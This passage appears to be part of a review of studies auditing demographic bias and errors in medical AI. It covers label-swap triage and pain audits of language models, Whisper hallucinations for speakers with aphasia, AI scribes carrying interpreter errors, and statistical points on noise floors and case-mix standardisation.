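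Horiuchi and colleagues also suggest that step-by-step thinking may reduce bias, but their evidence for this is weak. The basic prompt produced ten significant differences, the ten-fold prompt four and the chain-of-thought prompt none, when chance would give about five for each. The ten are not separate findings, because each shares a group's accuracy with at least one other. Three of them involve a single figure, Gemini's 28.9% accuracy on images for Hispanic women, which was significantly higher than its accuracy for white women, Black women and Hispanic men. The researchers tested whether overall accuracy differed between the prompts (it did not), but not whether the group differences did.

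The study is more useful as an upper limit on the size of the differences. No two groups it compared differed in accuracy by more than 3.6 percentage points, and GPT-5's accuracy from written descriptions stayed between 80.5% and 82.3% for every group and prompt. However, the cases had been online for years, so the models had probably trained on many of them, and a label may not change a diagnosis that a model has memorised.

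*FairMedQA* (Xiao and colleagues, 2025) also scored correctness, and reported much wider gaps. According to Young and Matthews, the benchmark has 4,806 pairs of medical questions built from 801 cases, and the accuracy of twelve models differed between groups by 3 to 19 percentage points. Chance could explain a gap of 3 points but not one of 19, because the standard error of a gap measured on 801 cases is about 1.6 points if the answer changes in one pair in five.

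One in five is a realistic rate of changed answers. Young and Matthews also cite Purkayastha and colleagues, who found that adding a description of the patient changed 20.3% of answers to medical exam questions across six models. This figure counts all changed answers, whether or not they were wrong, and Yang and colleagues found that paraphrasing alone also changes many answers.

### Audits that counted changed recommendations

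Most paired tests have no correct answer to score against, and measure only whether the recommendation changed. In the largest, published in *Nature Medicine*, a team at Mount Sinai in New York gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations (Mount Sinai, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, 2025). The models recommended advanced scans such as MRI more often for patients with a high income. They recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ (UCSF CODEX, *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*).

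An earlier version has results for each question. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, used 500 invented cases with 23 labels and an unlabelled control. They asked each model how urgent the case was, which tests to order, where to treat the patient and whether to arrange a mental health assessment. The models were far more sensitive to the labels on some questions than on others:

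| Question | Models with significant differences | Largest example |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health assessment | 9 of 9 | GPT-4o, homeless patients: 73.3% higher than control |
| Where to treat | 7 of 9 | Phi-3.5-mini, homeless patients: 13.6% higher |
| Further tests | 4 of 9 | Qwen-2-72B, high-income patients: 7.4% higher |
| Urgency | 2 of 9 | Gemma-2-9B, homeless patients: 3.0% higher |

With 23 labels and nine models, each question involved 207 comparisons, about ten of which would be significant by chance at a threshold of 0.05. The early version used that threshold without correction, so its small differences in urgency could easily be due to chance. The differences in mental health assessments were large and appeared in every model, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou reports that the patterns in the published version remained significant after correction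 for multiple comparisons.

The published version also came closer to measuring errors because it included a physician baseline as well as an unlabelled control (Healthcare Innovation, *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study*, 2025). According to UCSF CODEX, the differences did not match what doctors would recommend.

Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, looked only at urgency. They took about 190 real emergency patients from a public dataset, wrote 12 versions of each case (six racial groups and two sexes), and asked seven models for a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. After Bonferroni correction, which is slightly stricter than Holm's, race made a significant difference in five models and sex in three. GPT-4o mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and white men 3.05, a difference of two thirds of a level.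 Claude 3 Sonnet gave Black women an average of 2.52 and white men 3.10. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant differences.

White men had or tied for the lowest priority in three of the seven models. This is roughly the reverse of the usual pattern in human care, and Lee and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected. They did not compare the models' triage levels with a correct triage level, so a gap between 2.38 and 3.05 could mean that the model over-triages Native Hawaiian women, under-triages white men, or both.

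*EQUITRIAGE* reports the most dramatic flip rates, from 9.9% for GPT-4.1 Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron 3 Super, an NVIDIA model. Young and Matthews had decided beforehand to attribute any rate below 5% to chance, so all five models failed. But they had measured the instability floor for only one of the models, Gemini.

In one condition, they removed the name, age and gender from both texts in each pair and made the pronouns neutral, which should leave the two texts almost identical. Any remaining flips should come from instability, so their rate is a rough floor for the flip rates in the other conditions. The ratio in the table is how often the woman got the less urgent level divided by how often the man did.

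| Model | Flip rate with gender and name swapped | Ratio | Flip rate with name, age and gender removed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% | 0.99 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% | 0.93 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% | 0.99 |

Nearly all of Gemini's flips came from the swap. Nemotron's answers differed even more often when neither text mentioned gender, so its 43.8% flip rate may have almost nothing to do with gender. This comparison is approximate because removing the age also removes clinical information, which could make a model less certain.

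The strongest evidence in the audit comes from DeepSeek. Its flip rate was the same with or without gender in the text. The flips were evenly split when gender was left out, but went against the woman more than twice as often as against the man when it was included. The confidence interval for that ratio runs from 1.90 to 2.44, so the finding would survive any reasonable correction.

### The pain audit

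The pain audit could check models for disparities already seen in doctors' care. Doctors in the United States have long undertreated pain in Black and Hispanic patients. In one emergency department study that Young and Matthews cite, 45% of women received an opioid, compared with 56% of men with similar pain scores. Models might repeat these disparities if they learned medicine from texts that reflect them.

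Young and Matthews first tested four small open models on six cases, then extended the audit to 24 configurations of 17 models, where a configuration is one model at one setting, such as with reasoning on or off. Each case had eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. Either a label or a name indicated the patient's group, and the white man was the reference. Most of the evidence comes from Q-Pain, a public set of cases written by a clinician. In each of its 50 main cases, the model decides whether to offer the patient an opioid and, if so, at a low or high dose. Seventeen of the configurations answered these 50 cases. The audit collected 58,080 responses, of which 70 were unusable, and the commercial providers charged less than $16 in total.

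None of the 1,386 comparisons with the white man was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing across the whole study, and the equivalence tests show how large a difference could still exist. In the Q-Pain cases, the patient's race or sex did not noticeably change the models' pain ratings. Of 238 differences, 237 were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on a scale of 0 to 10, and the last narrowly missed that margin.

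The opioid results are less precise. For the decision to offer an opioid, 229 of 238 differences were equivalent to zero within 10 percentage points, as were 222 for the high dose. With a margin of 5 points, the numbers fall to 170 and 118. A gap as wide as the 11 points between men and women in the emergency study is therefore very unlikely in nearly all of the audit's comparisons, but a gap of 5 points could have gone undetected in many of them. The six original cases were too few to rule out even differences of about 20 points.

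The six differences that survived the narrower correction all involved explicit labels on the Q-Pain cases, and all went in the same direction.

| Configuration | Patient | Difference from the white man |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning off | Black man | pain rating +0.15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Black man | pain rating +0.15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Black man | opioid offered 10.3 points more often |
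| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Black woman | opioid offered 10.0 points more often |
| gpt-oss 120B, low effort | Black woman | pain rating +0.16 |
| Beam | Black woman | pain rating +0.17 |

Young and Matthews describe these as favouring Black patients, which is fair given the history of undertreatment. The differences in ratings are too small to matter clinically. The ten-point difference in how often an opioid was offered is large enough to matter, and a hospital considering that DeepSeek configuration should want to know whether the difference holds up on new cases.

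The result applies to a narrow task, in which the models read one short case and filled in a few fields, with a single sentence of explanation. In all 50 Q-Pain cases, the clinician's answer is to offer the opioid at the low dose, so the set can't show whether a model gives one group opioids when no patient in that situation should receive them. The audit was also exploratory, since Young and Matthews registered no hypotheses in advance.

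### Different labels and different questions

The audits differ in ways that their headlines leave out.

| Audit | Varied | Measured | Corrected for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues, emergency care | Race, gender identity, orientation, income, housing | Change in recommendation | Only in the published version |
| Horiuchi and colleagues, radiology | Race, sex | Accuracy | No |
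| Lee and colleagues, triage | Race, sex | Change in urgency | Yes |
| Young and Matthews, triage | Gender | Change in urgency | Between models only |
| Young and Matthews, pain | Race, sex | Change in pain rating and opioid choice | Yes |

The biggest effects in Omar and colleagues' audit came from labels that the pain audit didn't use, such as "homeless" or "transgender", and on a question it didn't include. The two audits are most comparable on the effect of race on a routine clinical decision, where the early version of the Omar audit found little. Llama 3.1 70B gave Black patients an urgency score 0.05 higher than the control, which is equivalent to 5 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Given the 5-point margins, the pain audit could have missed a difference of that size in its opioid questions.

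Other studies support this explanation. Young and Matthews cite a triage audit by Jarrett and colleagues that used patients' outcomes to decide which changes were harmful. A psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not. In the audit of children's triage by Aljohani and colleagues, a line about housing pushed answers in one direction. Social circumstances seem to affect these models more than race or sex does, perhaps because a patient's circumstances carry some clinical information.

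Two audits of pain treatment disagree much more about the size of the differences between patient groups than about who gets more opioids. *LLM-Guided Pain Management* tested ten models on 1,000 cases of acute pain, half of them in cancer patients, with 34 versions of each case. According to Leyfman's summary in *Socio-Demographic Gaps in Pain Management Guided by Large Language Models*, the models often gave Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients more or stronger opioids, and also rated these groups as high-risk. For Black patients, this is the same direction as in the six surviving differences above.

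Lee and colleagues found large differences by race and sex on an ordinary triage question, so the type of task explains less of their results. Another possible explanation is that they tested older models.

### Newer models and step-by-step reasoning

In 2021, *Q-Pain* found significant differences between race and gender groups in GPT-2 and GPT-3. *Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations* (Young, Enichen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real cases, each with every combination of race and sex, and neither attribute affected the pain ratings or the opioids recommended. Young and Matthews (a different Young) read this change as evidence that later training removed the most direct form of the bias, at least in short tasks. Their reading also fits Lee and colleagues' results, since o3-mini, the only reasoning model among the seven tested,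 showed no significant differences.

It does not fit the Mount Sinai team's results with a newer model on their own cases. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases with 32 labels and an unlabelled control. They found no improvement over GPT-4o, and GPT-5 seemed worse on several measures. This is the cleanest comparison of generations available, because the cases and questions stayed the same. In the pain audit, Beam, an open model released only in October 2026, had the largest difference in ratings. Some effects of race and sex may have shrunk between generations, but the effects of social labels remain.

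Step-by-step reasoning has no consistent effect either. In Lee and colleagues' audit, fewer differences were significant with a chain-of-thought prompt, although for GPT-4o the combination of race and sex was significant only with that prompt. In *EQUITRIAGE*, such a prompt raised the flip rate in four of the five models. DeepSeek's rate rose from 12.0% to 57.5%, while its ratio of flips against women to flips against men fell from 2.15 to 1.35. In the pain audit, four of the six surviving differences came from configurations with reasoning on.

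Noise is one possible reason for the mixed results. Two runs of the same prompt have more places to diverge when the answers are longer. If reasoning makes a model less stable, it can turn a significant difference into a non-significant one without making the model fairer. Neither triage audit measured a noise floor with the chain-of-thought prompt, so their results can't distinguish less bias from more noise.

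### Labels, names and rankings

If labels trigger caution, names might reveal a bias that labels hide. Young and Matthews expected this but did not find it. The average pain rating was higher for Black than for white patients in 15 of 17 configurations with labels, by a median of 0.03 points, and in 12 of 17 with names, by a median of 0.02. Labels seem to have raised ratings slightly more than names did, but names did not reveal any disadvantage. The test was incomplete for sex because the Q-Pain text kept the patient's pronouns even when a name replaced the label.

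The choice of cue can still change the conclusion about a particular model, as it did for Gemini in the triage audit. Tonneau and colleagues studied this on a much larger scale, with 14.8 million prompts. Young and Matthews report that different cues for the same group changed the models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped, and that conclusions about bias varied in size and direction. An audit that uses one kind of cue is therefore evidence about that cue. But the choice of cue does not explain why the Mount Sinai and pain audits disagree, since both used explicit labels.

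The form of the question also matters. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) planned 36 comparisons in advance, covering hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only by name. By Young and Matthews' account, none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and whether the model was asked to rate or rank applicants made about as much difference as the applicants' group. This could happen because a model that rates two patients 8 out of 10 has treated them equally, but if it has to rank them, it must put one first, and even a very slight preference can decide which.

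All of the audits in the table above tested judgments about one patient at a time, so that format can't explain why their results disagree. But it limits how far their null results apply to a crowded emergency department, where staff often have to decide whom to see first.

### Noise, ceilings and sample size

Instability explains some of the alarming figures, especially flip rates like Nemotron's. It can't explain differences with a consistent direction, such as Lee and colleagues' gaps between groups or the extra mental health assessments in Omar and colleagues' audit. In the pain audit, Young and Matthews measured a floor for every configuration. Changing the patient's identity raised the rate of changed answers above that floor by a median of only half a percentage point.

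The most serious weakness of the pain audit's null results is that the models' answers left little room for differences to appear. In the nine configurations that nearly always offered the white man an opioid, 3 of 126 comparisons failed the 10-point equivalence test, against 6 of 112 elsewhere, so the ceiling made the models look slightly more equal than they might otherwise have. The pain ratings were also coarse. In the first stage, the models used only two to four different numbers across all their answers. Llama 3.2 3B gave each case the same rating for every patient in every run, so its perfect equality shows only that nothing except the case affected its ratings.

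Young and Matthews's pain audit also had only 50 cases, compared with 500 in the early version of Omar and colleagues' study, so its confidence intervals would be about three times as wide if everything else were equal. That is enough to hide small differences, but a 73% increase would have been obvious with 50 cases.

A simple count of positive and negative studies is therefore a poor guide. According to Young and Matthews, one review of 24 studies found that over 90% reported gender or racial bias. Such a count would include the radiology study as positive, even though it found no more significant differences than chance would produce. The studies are also not all independent. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) and *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues,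 2026) share authors with the Mount Sinai emergency audit. The dizziness audit follows much the same design, but it ran each version ten times, as measuring a floor requires. Repeating the shared design in another specialty will not reveal any flaw in that design.

Two audits of the same model may get different results because they ran different copies of it. Young and Matthews ran Gemma 3 12B twice, once on their own computer with its weights compressed to 4 bits, and once at 16 bits through a commercial provider. The pain ratings barely changed. But with explicit labels, the 16-bit copy recommended the high opioid dose for the white man in 31% of replies, and the compressed copy in 6%. The software and prompt format also differed, so compression may not be the cause. Young and Matthews found no change in the differences between groups, but a copy that recommends the high dose for the white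 man only 6% of the time cannot recommend it much less often for anyone else. An audit of the compressed copy could therefore miss a disadvantage that patients would face with the 16-bit copy.

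## Errors that enter through how patients speak and write

The paired tests in the previous section indicated the patient's group to the model through a label or a name. A model that gets no such information can still fail one group more often, because groups differ in how they talk and write. Patients may pause longer, pronounce a drug's name differently, switch languages mid-sentence or leave typos in their messages. Any of these can cause errors that swapping a label cannot expose.

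### Invented sentences

The best-studied case comes from speech recognition. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's speech-to-text system, Whisper, on interviews from a research archive. Some of the 437 speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and makes it hard to produce speech, and the rest were controls. The researchers cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and ran them through Whisper twice in the spring of 2023.

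Most of the transcripts were accurate, but Whisper sometimes kept producing text after the speaker had stopped. One person said "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl. It invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. The researchers judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text to be harmful, because they contained violence, made-up names or illnesses, or false signs of authority such as a web address.

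The difference between the groups is less certain than its p-value of 0.019 suggests. A plain comparison of segments gives about that value, but each person contributed about 30 segments, and segments from the same person are not independent. The rates are also probably too low. The researchers looked for invented text only where the two runs differed, so they would have missed any sentence that Whisper invented identically both times.

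Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses were the cause, because a pause gives Whisper background noise to transcribe instead of speech. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% in the control group.

### Why adjusting for pauses does not remove the gap

If aphasia lengthens pauses, and pauses make Whisper invent text, then pauses *mediate* the effect of aphasia on errors. Suppose Whisper invents text in 1% of segments with short pauses and 3% of segments with long ones, whoever is speaking. Suppose also that 60% of segments from people with aphasia have long pauses, against 10% from everyone else. The error rates are then

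with aphasia: 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 3% = 2.2%

without aphasia: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 3% = 1.2%

Among segments with similar pauses, the error rate is the same for people with and without aphasia. Adjusting for pauses therefore removes the difference between the groups and correctly explains it. But people with aphasia still get nearly twice as many invented sentences in their records, and they can't choose to pause less.

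Statisticians call the difference that remains after adjusting for pauses the direct effect and the part due to pauses the indirect effect. Patients experience the total of the two. A developer needs the adjusted figure to know what to fix, while a hospital deciding whether to use the system needs the unadjusted one. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier case mix example, but here pauses are a symptom of the condition that defines the group, so matching on them means comparing people with mild aphasia to unusually hesitant people without it.

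The real data are less clear-cut than this example. Koenecke and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the segments with full demographic data. By a rough calculation from their coefficients, the longer pauses of speakers with aphasia raise the odds of invented text in Whisper's transcripts by about 28%. These speakers also say fewer words per segment (12 against 16), which lowers the odds by about 20%, so the two indirect effects nearly cancel. With pauses and word count held equal, aphasia is associated with odds about 44% higher, close to the unadjusted difference of 42%. The 44% is imprecise, with a confidence interval from slightly lower odds to more than double.

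Among 2,352 segments matched on pauses, speed of speech and demographics, Whisper still invented text more often for speakers with aphasia, in about 2% of segments compared with 0.6% for speakers without it. (The appendix prints these rates as 0.02% and 0.006%, which would be less than one segment, so they must be proportions.) Pauses therefore explain at most part of the difference. False starts and slurred words may also matter.

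### Newer versions and attempted fixes

Whisper had improved by December 2023. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 segments that had produced invented text, only 12 still did, 9 of them from speakers with aphasia. Invented text had appeared in 83% of the original transcripts of these segments, so luck cannot explain the drop. Products from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced no invented text on these segments, but the comparison favours them because the researchers had selected segments on which Whisper failed. The same caveat applies to *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a modified version of Whisper that produced no harmful inventions on the same recordings but got stuck repeating itself on 10 of them.

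Later versions of Whisper still produce text when nobody is speaking. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) played Whisper 800 clips of sounds such as traffic or rain. The small model produced text for 23.5% of them and the much larger large-v3 for 44%. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that the fault can also spread, because developers train other speech models on Whisper's transcripts.

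Several fixes work well on clips like these. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala cut the rate from 44% to 8% by adjusting the model's internal activity whenever a clip appeared to contain no speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a related method cut the rate for large-v3 from 87% to 27% on a different test set.

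A model that more readily marks audio as silence will sometimes miss real speech. In the tuning data for large-v3, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's fix rejected 1.9% of genuine speech, and a stronger version rejected 9.7%. That speech came from audiobooks, whose readers rarely stop mid-sentence, so people with aphasia could lose much more. *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024) reports a word error rate of 24.5% for Dutch speakers with aphasia and 12.0% for healthy older speakers. The worst errors were invented passages and speech that the model wrongly marked as silence. A fix for the invented passages could therefore increase omissions for the same patients.

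Flagging a doubtful passage for a person to check would be safer than deleting it. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) worked with real speech instead of noise and found that signals inside Whisper identified invented text better than analysis of the transcript did.

### From the recording to the clinical note

An AI scribe records a visit, transcribes it and passes the transcript to a language model, which writes the note. Developers usually measure the transcription step by its word error rate:

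WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words actually spoken.

Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, measured this rate for older patients talking to nurses at home in New York. Amazon's general system had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, and its medical system had rates of 54% and 37%. Whisper's median rates were 75% and 72%, and the difference was not significant. Ronquillo (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, cites the study as showing that all four systems tested were significantly worse for Black patients, but the study found a significant difference only for Amazon's two.

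Even the Amazon result is tentative, because the 860 utterances came from five Black and five white patients. There are 252 ways to split ten people into two groups of five, so a permutation test on patients cannot give a two-sided p-value below 2/252, or 0.008. The reported value for the medical system is 0.0012, which suggests that the test treated each utterance as if it came from a different person. One patient with a faint voice could account for much of the gap. Short utterances had far more errors, but utterance length probably doesn't explain the gap, because both groups averaged about 13 words. The direction of the gap fits earlier research outside medicine, in which commercial systems made nearly twice as many errors for African American speakers as for white speakers.

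*AI-Generated Clinical Summaries* describes a simulation that tested whether accents affect the number of errors in an AI scribe's finished notes. The researchers generated speech from transcripts of five consultations, using every pairing of doctor and patient from seven voices, most with different English accents. Neither the patient's accent (p = 0.85) nor the doctor's made a significant difference.

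This is good evidence that pronunciation alone had no large effect on that scribe. But a synthetic voice reading a tidy transcript lacks the hesitation, unfamiliar grammar and switching between languages that can accompany a real accent. A study of Whisper by Graham and Roll, cited by Zolnoori and colleagues, found more errors for non-native accents, especially when the speaker's first language was tonal, such as Vietnamese.

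The simulation also included recordings of people with speech impairments. The scribe recognised nearly every word from speakers with a cleft palate or a vowel disorder, but far fewer from speakers with a phonological impairment, who tend to drop or swap sounds. For these recordings the researchers measured word recognition, not errors in notes. The result is not directly comparable with the one for accents, because a note can still be accurate when many words are misheard, provided the important ones are right.

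### When an interpreter makes the mistake

Some errors in an AI scribe's notes begin with the interpreter. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) scripted five consultations between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient or caregiver, and planted 20 interpreter errors in them. Of the two commercial scribes tested, the first carried 11 of the errors into its notes (55%) and the second carried 12 (60%). In one scenario the patient said in Spanish that they did not hear well and sometimes had ringing in one ear. The interpreter mentioned only the ringing, and the first scribe wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems".

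The two scribes carried over far more errors when the interpreter misreported the patient's Spanish (8 and 10 of 10) than when the interpreter misreported the clinician's English (3 and 2 of 10). The scribes had the clinician's original English to work from, which may be why they could often ignore the faulty Spanish. The first scribe sometimes worked from the patient's original Spanish too, and recorded wheezing that the interpreter had left out.

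In another scenario, the clinician prescribed Tylenol every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient to take it every four. Both notes said six hours, so the study counts this as an error that did not spread. But the patient would have gone home with the wrong instruction, and the record would not have shown the error.

These errors follow language group almost by definition, since patients who share their clinician's language need no interpreter. The study does not show whether the scribes made things worse, because it did not compare their notes with notes by clinicians. A clinician who spoke no Spanish would also have written down what the interpreter said. Some classifications are debatable. If unsupported denials, such as the one about hearing, do not count as interpreter errors, the rates fall to 45% and 55%.

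Larger tests in realistic conditions are scarce. Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues (*Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India*, 2026) found no large public set of real consultations for testing scribes in India, although hospitals and clinics there already use them widely. Indian consultations often last about two minutes and mix several languages, and relatives may speak for the patient, so a scribe can easily attribute a symptom to the wrong person. The four organisations they interviewed each relied on private tests, which a hospital cannot compare.

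### Typos, tone and long sentences

Written messages raise the same problem. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, took about 200 patient messages and altered each in nine ways that should not have affected the advice. Four models, including GPT-4, then answered the messages. A smaller model recorded whether the advice was to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral.

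The researchers also reran the original messages to measure how often the answers changed when the wording stayed the same, and subtracted that rate. The figures below show the remaining changes in the advice to manage at home, in percentage points.

| Alteration | Advice changed | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful, dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain, anxious language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
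| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Changes in advice towards managing at home rose by an average of 4.6 points. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes a 7% to 9% rise in advice to self-manage, but that range is for changed advice in either direction. Overall accuracy did not change, so the alterations must have corrected roughly as many answers as they spoiled, which makes a net loss of care less certain than the last column suggests.

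After some alterations, the models also made more errors for women than for men, about 7% more when the alteration was extra spaces. But the women and men in the dataset had different complaints, which could explain part of that gap.

Gourabathina and colleagues also did not measure how often any group writes in these ways. They used extra spaces and typos to represent patients with limited English or little experience of computers, and colourful language to represent patients with a dramatic manner. As with pauses, typos create an indirect effect only if they increase errors and one group makes them more often than another. If typos add 1.8 percentage points of wrong advice, and 60% of one group's messages contain them against 20% of another's, the gap is 0.4 × 1.8, or about 0.7 points. The 1.8 is the study's estimate, but the 60% and 20% are invented for this example.

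In a follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five models and ten doctors on cases with similar alterations. No doctor saw two versions of the same case. GPT-4o matched the doctors on the original cases, with 91.7% accuracy against 90.5%, but its accuracy fell 10 points when the language became colourful. This time the models tended to recommend unnecessary care, and altered messages often made this worse. Changes in tone seem to cause errors in these models reliably, but the direction of the errors depends on the model and the task.

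Rewriting a message might also make the patient sound sicker, so the researchers repeated the analysis on only the cases where the doctors' majority recommendation stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2, while the doctors gained 0.8. The doctors' results were stable partly because the researchers had dropped the cases where the doctors changed their recommendation. The models' losses are more informative, since they occurred where the doctors saw no reason to change the advice.

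In mental health questions, it is hard to separate who is writing from how they write. In *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026) built 2,075 prompts from four elements: the user's background, the topic, the situation and the tone. Of Llama 3.3's answers, 6.5% contained hallucinations and 13.2% contained omissions. The omission rate was 36.2% for prompts about crisis and suicide.

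The researchers then matched failures with successes on three of the elements and compared the fourth. Only the description of the situation differed between them. In prompts that led to omissions, it was longer (21.6 words versus 12.9), harder to read and vaguer about who "he" or "they" referred to. Tone made no significant difference in these matched comparisons, although the abstract lists it as one of the main risk factors.

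User background made no difference either, but this null result is almost no evidence that background doesn't matter. Only 1.9% of the prompts identified the writer as a woman, so only two or three of the 135 matched omissions would have involved such a prompt. The result for reading difficulty also doesn't fit the usual assumption that less educated patients are at greater risk, because the prompts that failed used more complex language.

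### Building a test of delivery

A test of delivery keeps the content of a message or consultation the same and varies how the patient expresses it. For speech, the simplest way to do this is to edit recordings. A researcher can lengthen the silences in a fluent speaker's recording, or shorten those in the recording of a speaker with aphasia, and see whether the rate of invented text rises or falls with them. This would test the effect of pauses directly, which a regression on existing recordings cannot do.

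Voice synthesis can vary other features of speech besides pauses. *AphaVoice* (2026) describes a system that reads a script with the repeated words, false starts and fillers typical of aphasia. Speech from actors or real patients is closer to clinical use but harder to control. With any of these methods, each group needs several voices so that the peculiarities of one voice aren't mistaken for an effect of the group, just as an audit of names needs several names.

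For written messages, people from each patient group being compared can put the same list of facts into their own words or language. Clinicians who don't know the purpose of the test should check that every version contains the same facts, because a translation or a rewrite in an anxious tone can easily add or lose a symptom. Testers should also run the unaltered message several times to measure how much the AI's answers vary when the message stays the same, as a baseline for judging differences between versions.

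Word error rate is a poor way to score the results. Suppose a patient says, "Um, well, I am not allergic to penicillin."

| Transcript | Word error rate | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| I am not allergic to penicillin | 25% | None |
| Um, well, I am allergic to penicillin | 12.5% | Reverses the allergy |

The harmless transcript has twice the error rate of the dangerous one. This can distort comparisons between groups, because a group that uses more fillers will have a higher word error rate even if the system only leaves out the fillers. In the home care study, Black patients had the higher word error rate on Amazon's systems, but the systems got more medical terms wrong for white patients. The data contained only 21 such terms, too few to show which group had the more dangerous transcripts.

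A better score starts with a list of the facts in the script, each with a severity that clinicians assign before the test. The list should include the details that *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* identifies as persistent problems: drug names, measurements, negations, and left and right. Graders then record whether each fact is correct, altered or missing in the final note, and list anything invented. Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective*, also call for measures beyond word error rate and for speech data that represent real patients.

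The researcher should also keep the transcript, where the product allows it. Rabotin and colleagues had only the notes, so they could not tell whether a scribe had transcribed the Spanish wrongly or had transcribed it correctly but used the interpreter's version in the note. The researcher should check human transcripts as well. In *Who Decides if AI is Fair* (2021), a gap in word error rate between rural and urban speakers disappeared after the researchers corrected the human transcripts.

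A test in which every patient follows the same script will miss errors caused by what patients leave out, however well it is scored. Someone who struggles to speak, or who talks through an interpreter, may mention fewer symptoms, but the script makes every patient report the same facts.

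## Comparing groups in real patient records

Real records include information that a scripted test leaves out, such as what happened to the patient afterwards. But the auditor can't control the comparison, because patients in different groups also differ in age, illness and the hospitals they go to.

Real notes can also signal a patient's group without naming it. *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* reports how often stigmatising terms appeared in 15 million notes on 851,130 patients. The terms appeared in the notes of 3.1% of all patients and 15.9% of those who had experienced homelessness, whose odds were therefore about six times as high. Some of the gap comes from other differences, such as chronic illness and substance use. After adjusting for these, the odds ratio for homelessness was 2.4.

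Young and Matthews cite an audit by Huang and colleagues in which models recommended less aggressive care as the amount of stigmatising language in the notes increased. A paired test that adds the word "homeless" to an invented case would miss this effect, because the rest of the note stays neutral.

*Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* describes work by Banerjee and colleagues in which AI models identified patients' self-reported race from scans alone, even when the images were so degraded that experts could not tell they were medical images. A model may therefore still respond to race after it has been deleted from the record.

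### Standardising the case mix

Suppose a model errs on 2% of easy cases and 12% of hard ones, whoever the patient is, and group B has more hard cases.

| | Easy cases | Errors | Hard cases | Errors | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 900 | 18 | 100 | 12 | 3% |
| **Group B** | 500 | 10 | 500 | 60 | 7% |

Standardisation calculates what each group's error rate would be if both had the same mix of cases:

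standardised rate = Σ s(k) × e(k)

where e(k) is the group's error rate at difficulty level k, s(k) is the share of that level in the common mix, and the sum runs over all levels. The two groups together have 1,400 easy cases and 600 hard ones, so the shares are 70% and 30%. Both groups then have a rate of 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 12% = 5%, and the gap disappears.

Any common mix of cases would give the two groups equal standardised error rates here, because the model does equally well for both at each level of difficulty. Suppose instead that it erred on 16% of group B's hard cases. With group A's mix, the standardised rates would be 3.0% for group A and 3.4% for group B. With group B's mix, they would be 7% and 9%, a gap five times as large, although the model is the same. An auditor should therefore publish the error rates at each level along with the standardised figure.

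### Cases that are hard because the notes are thin

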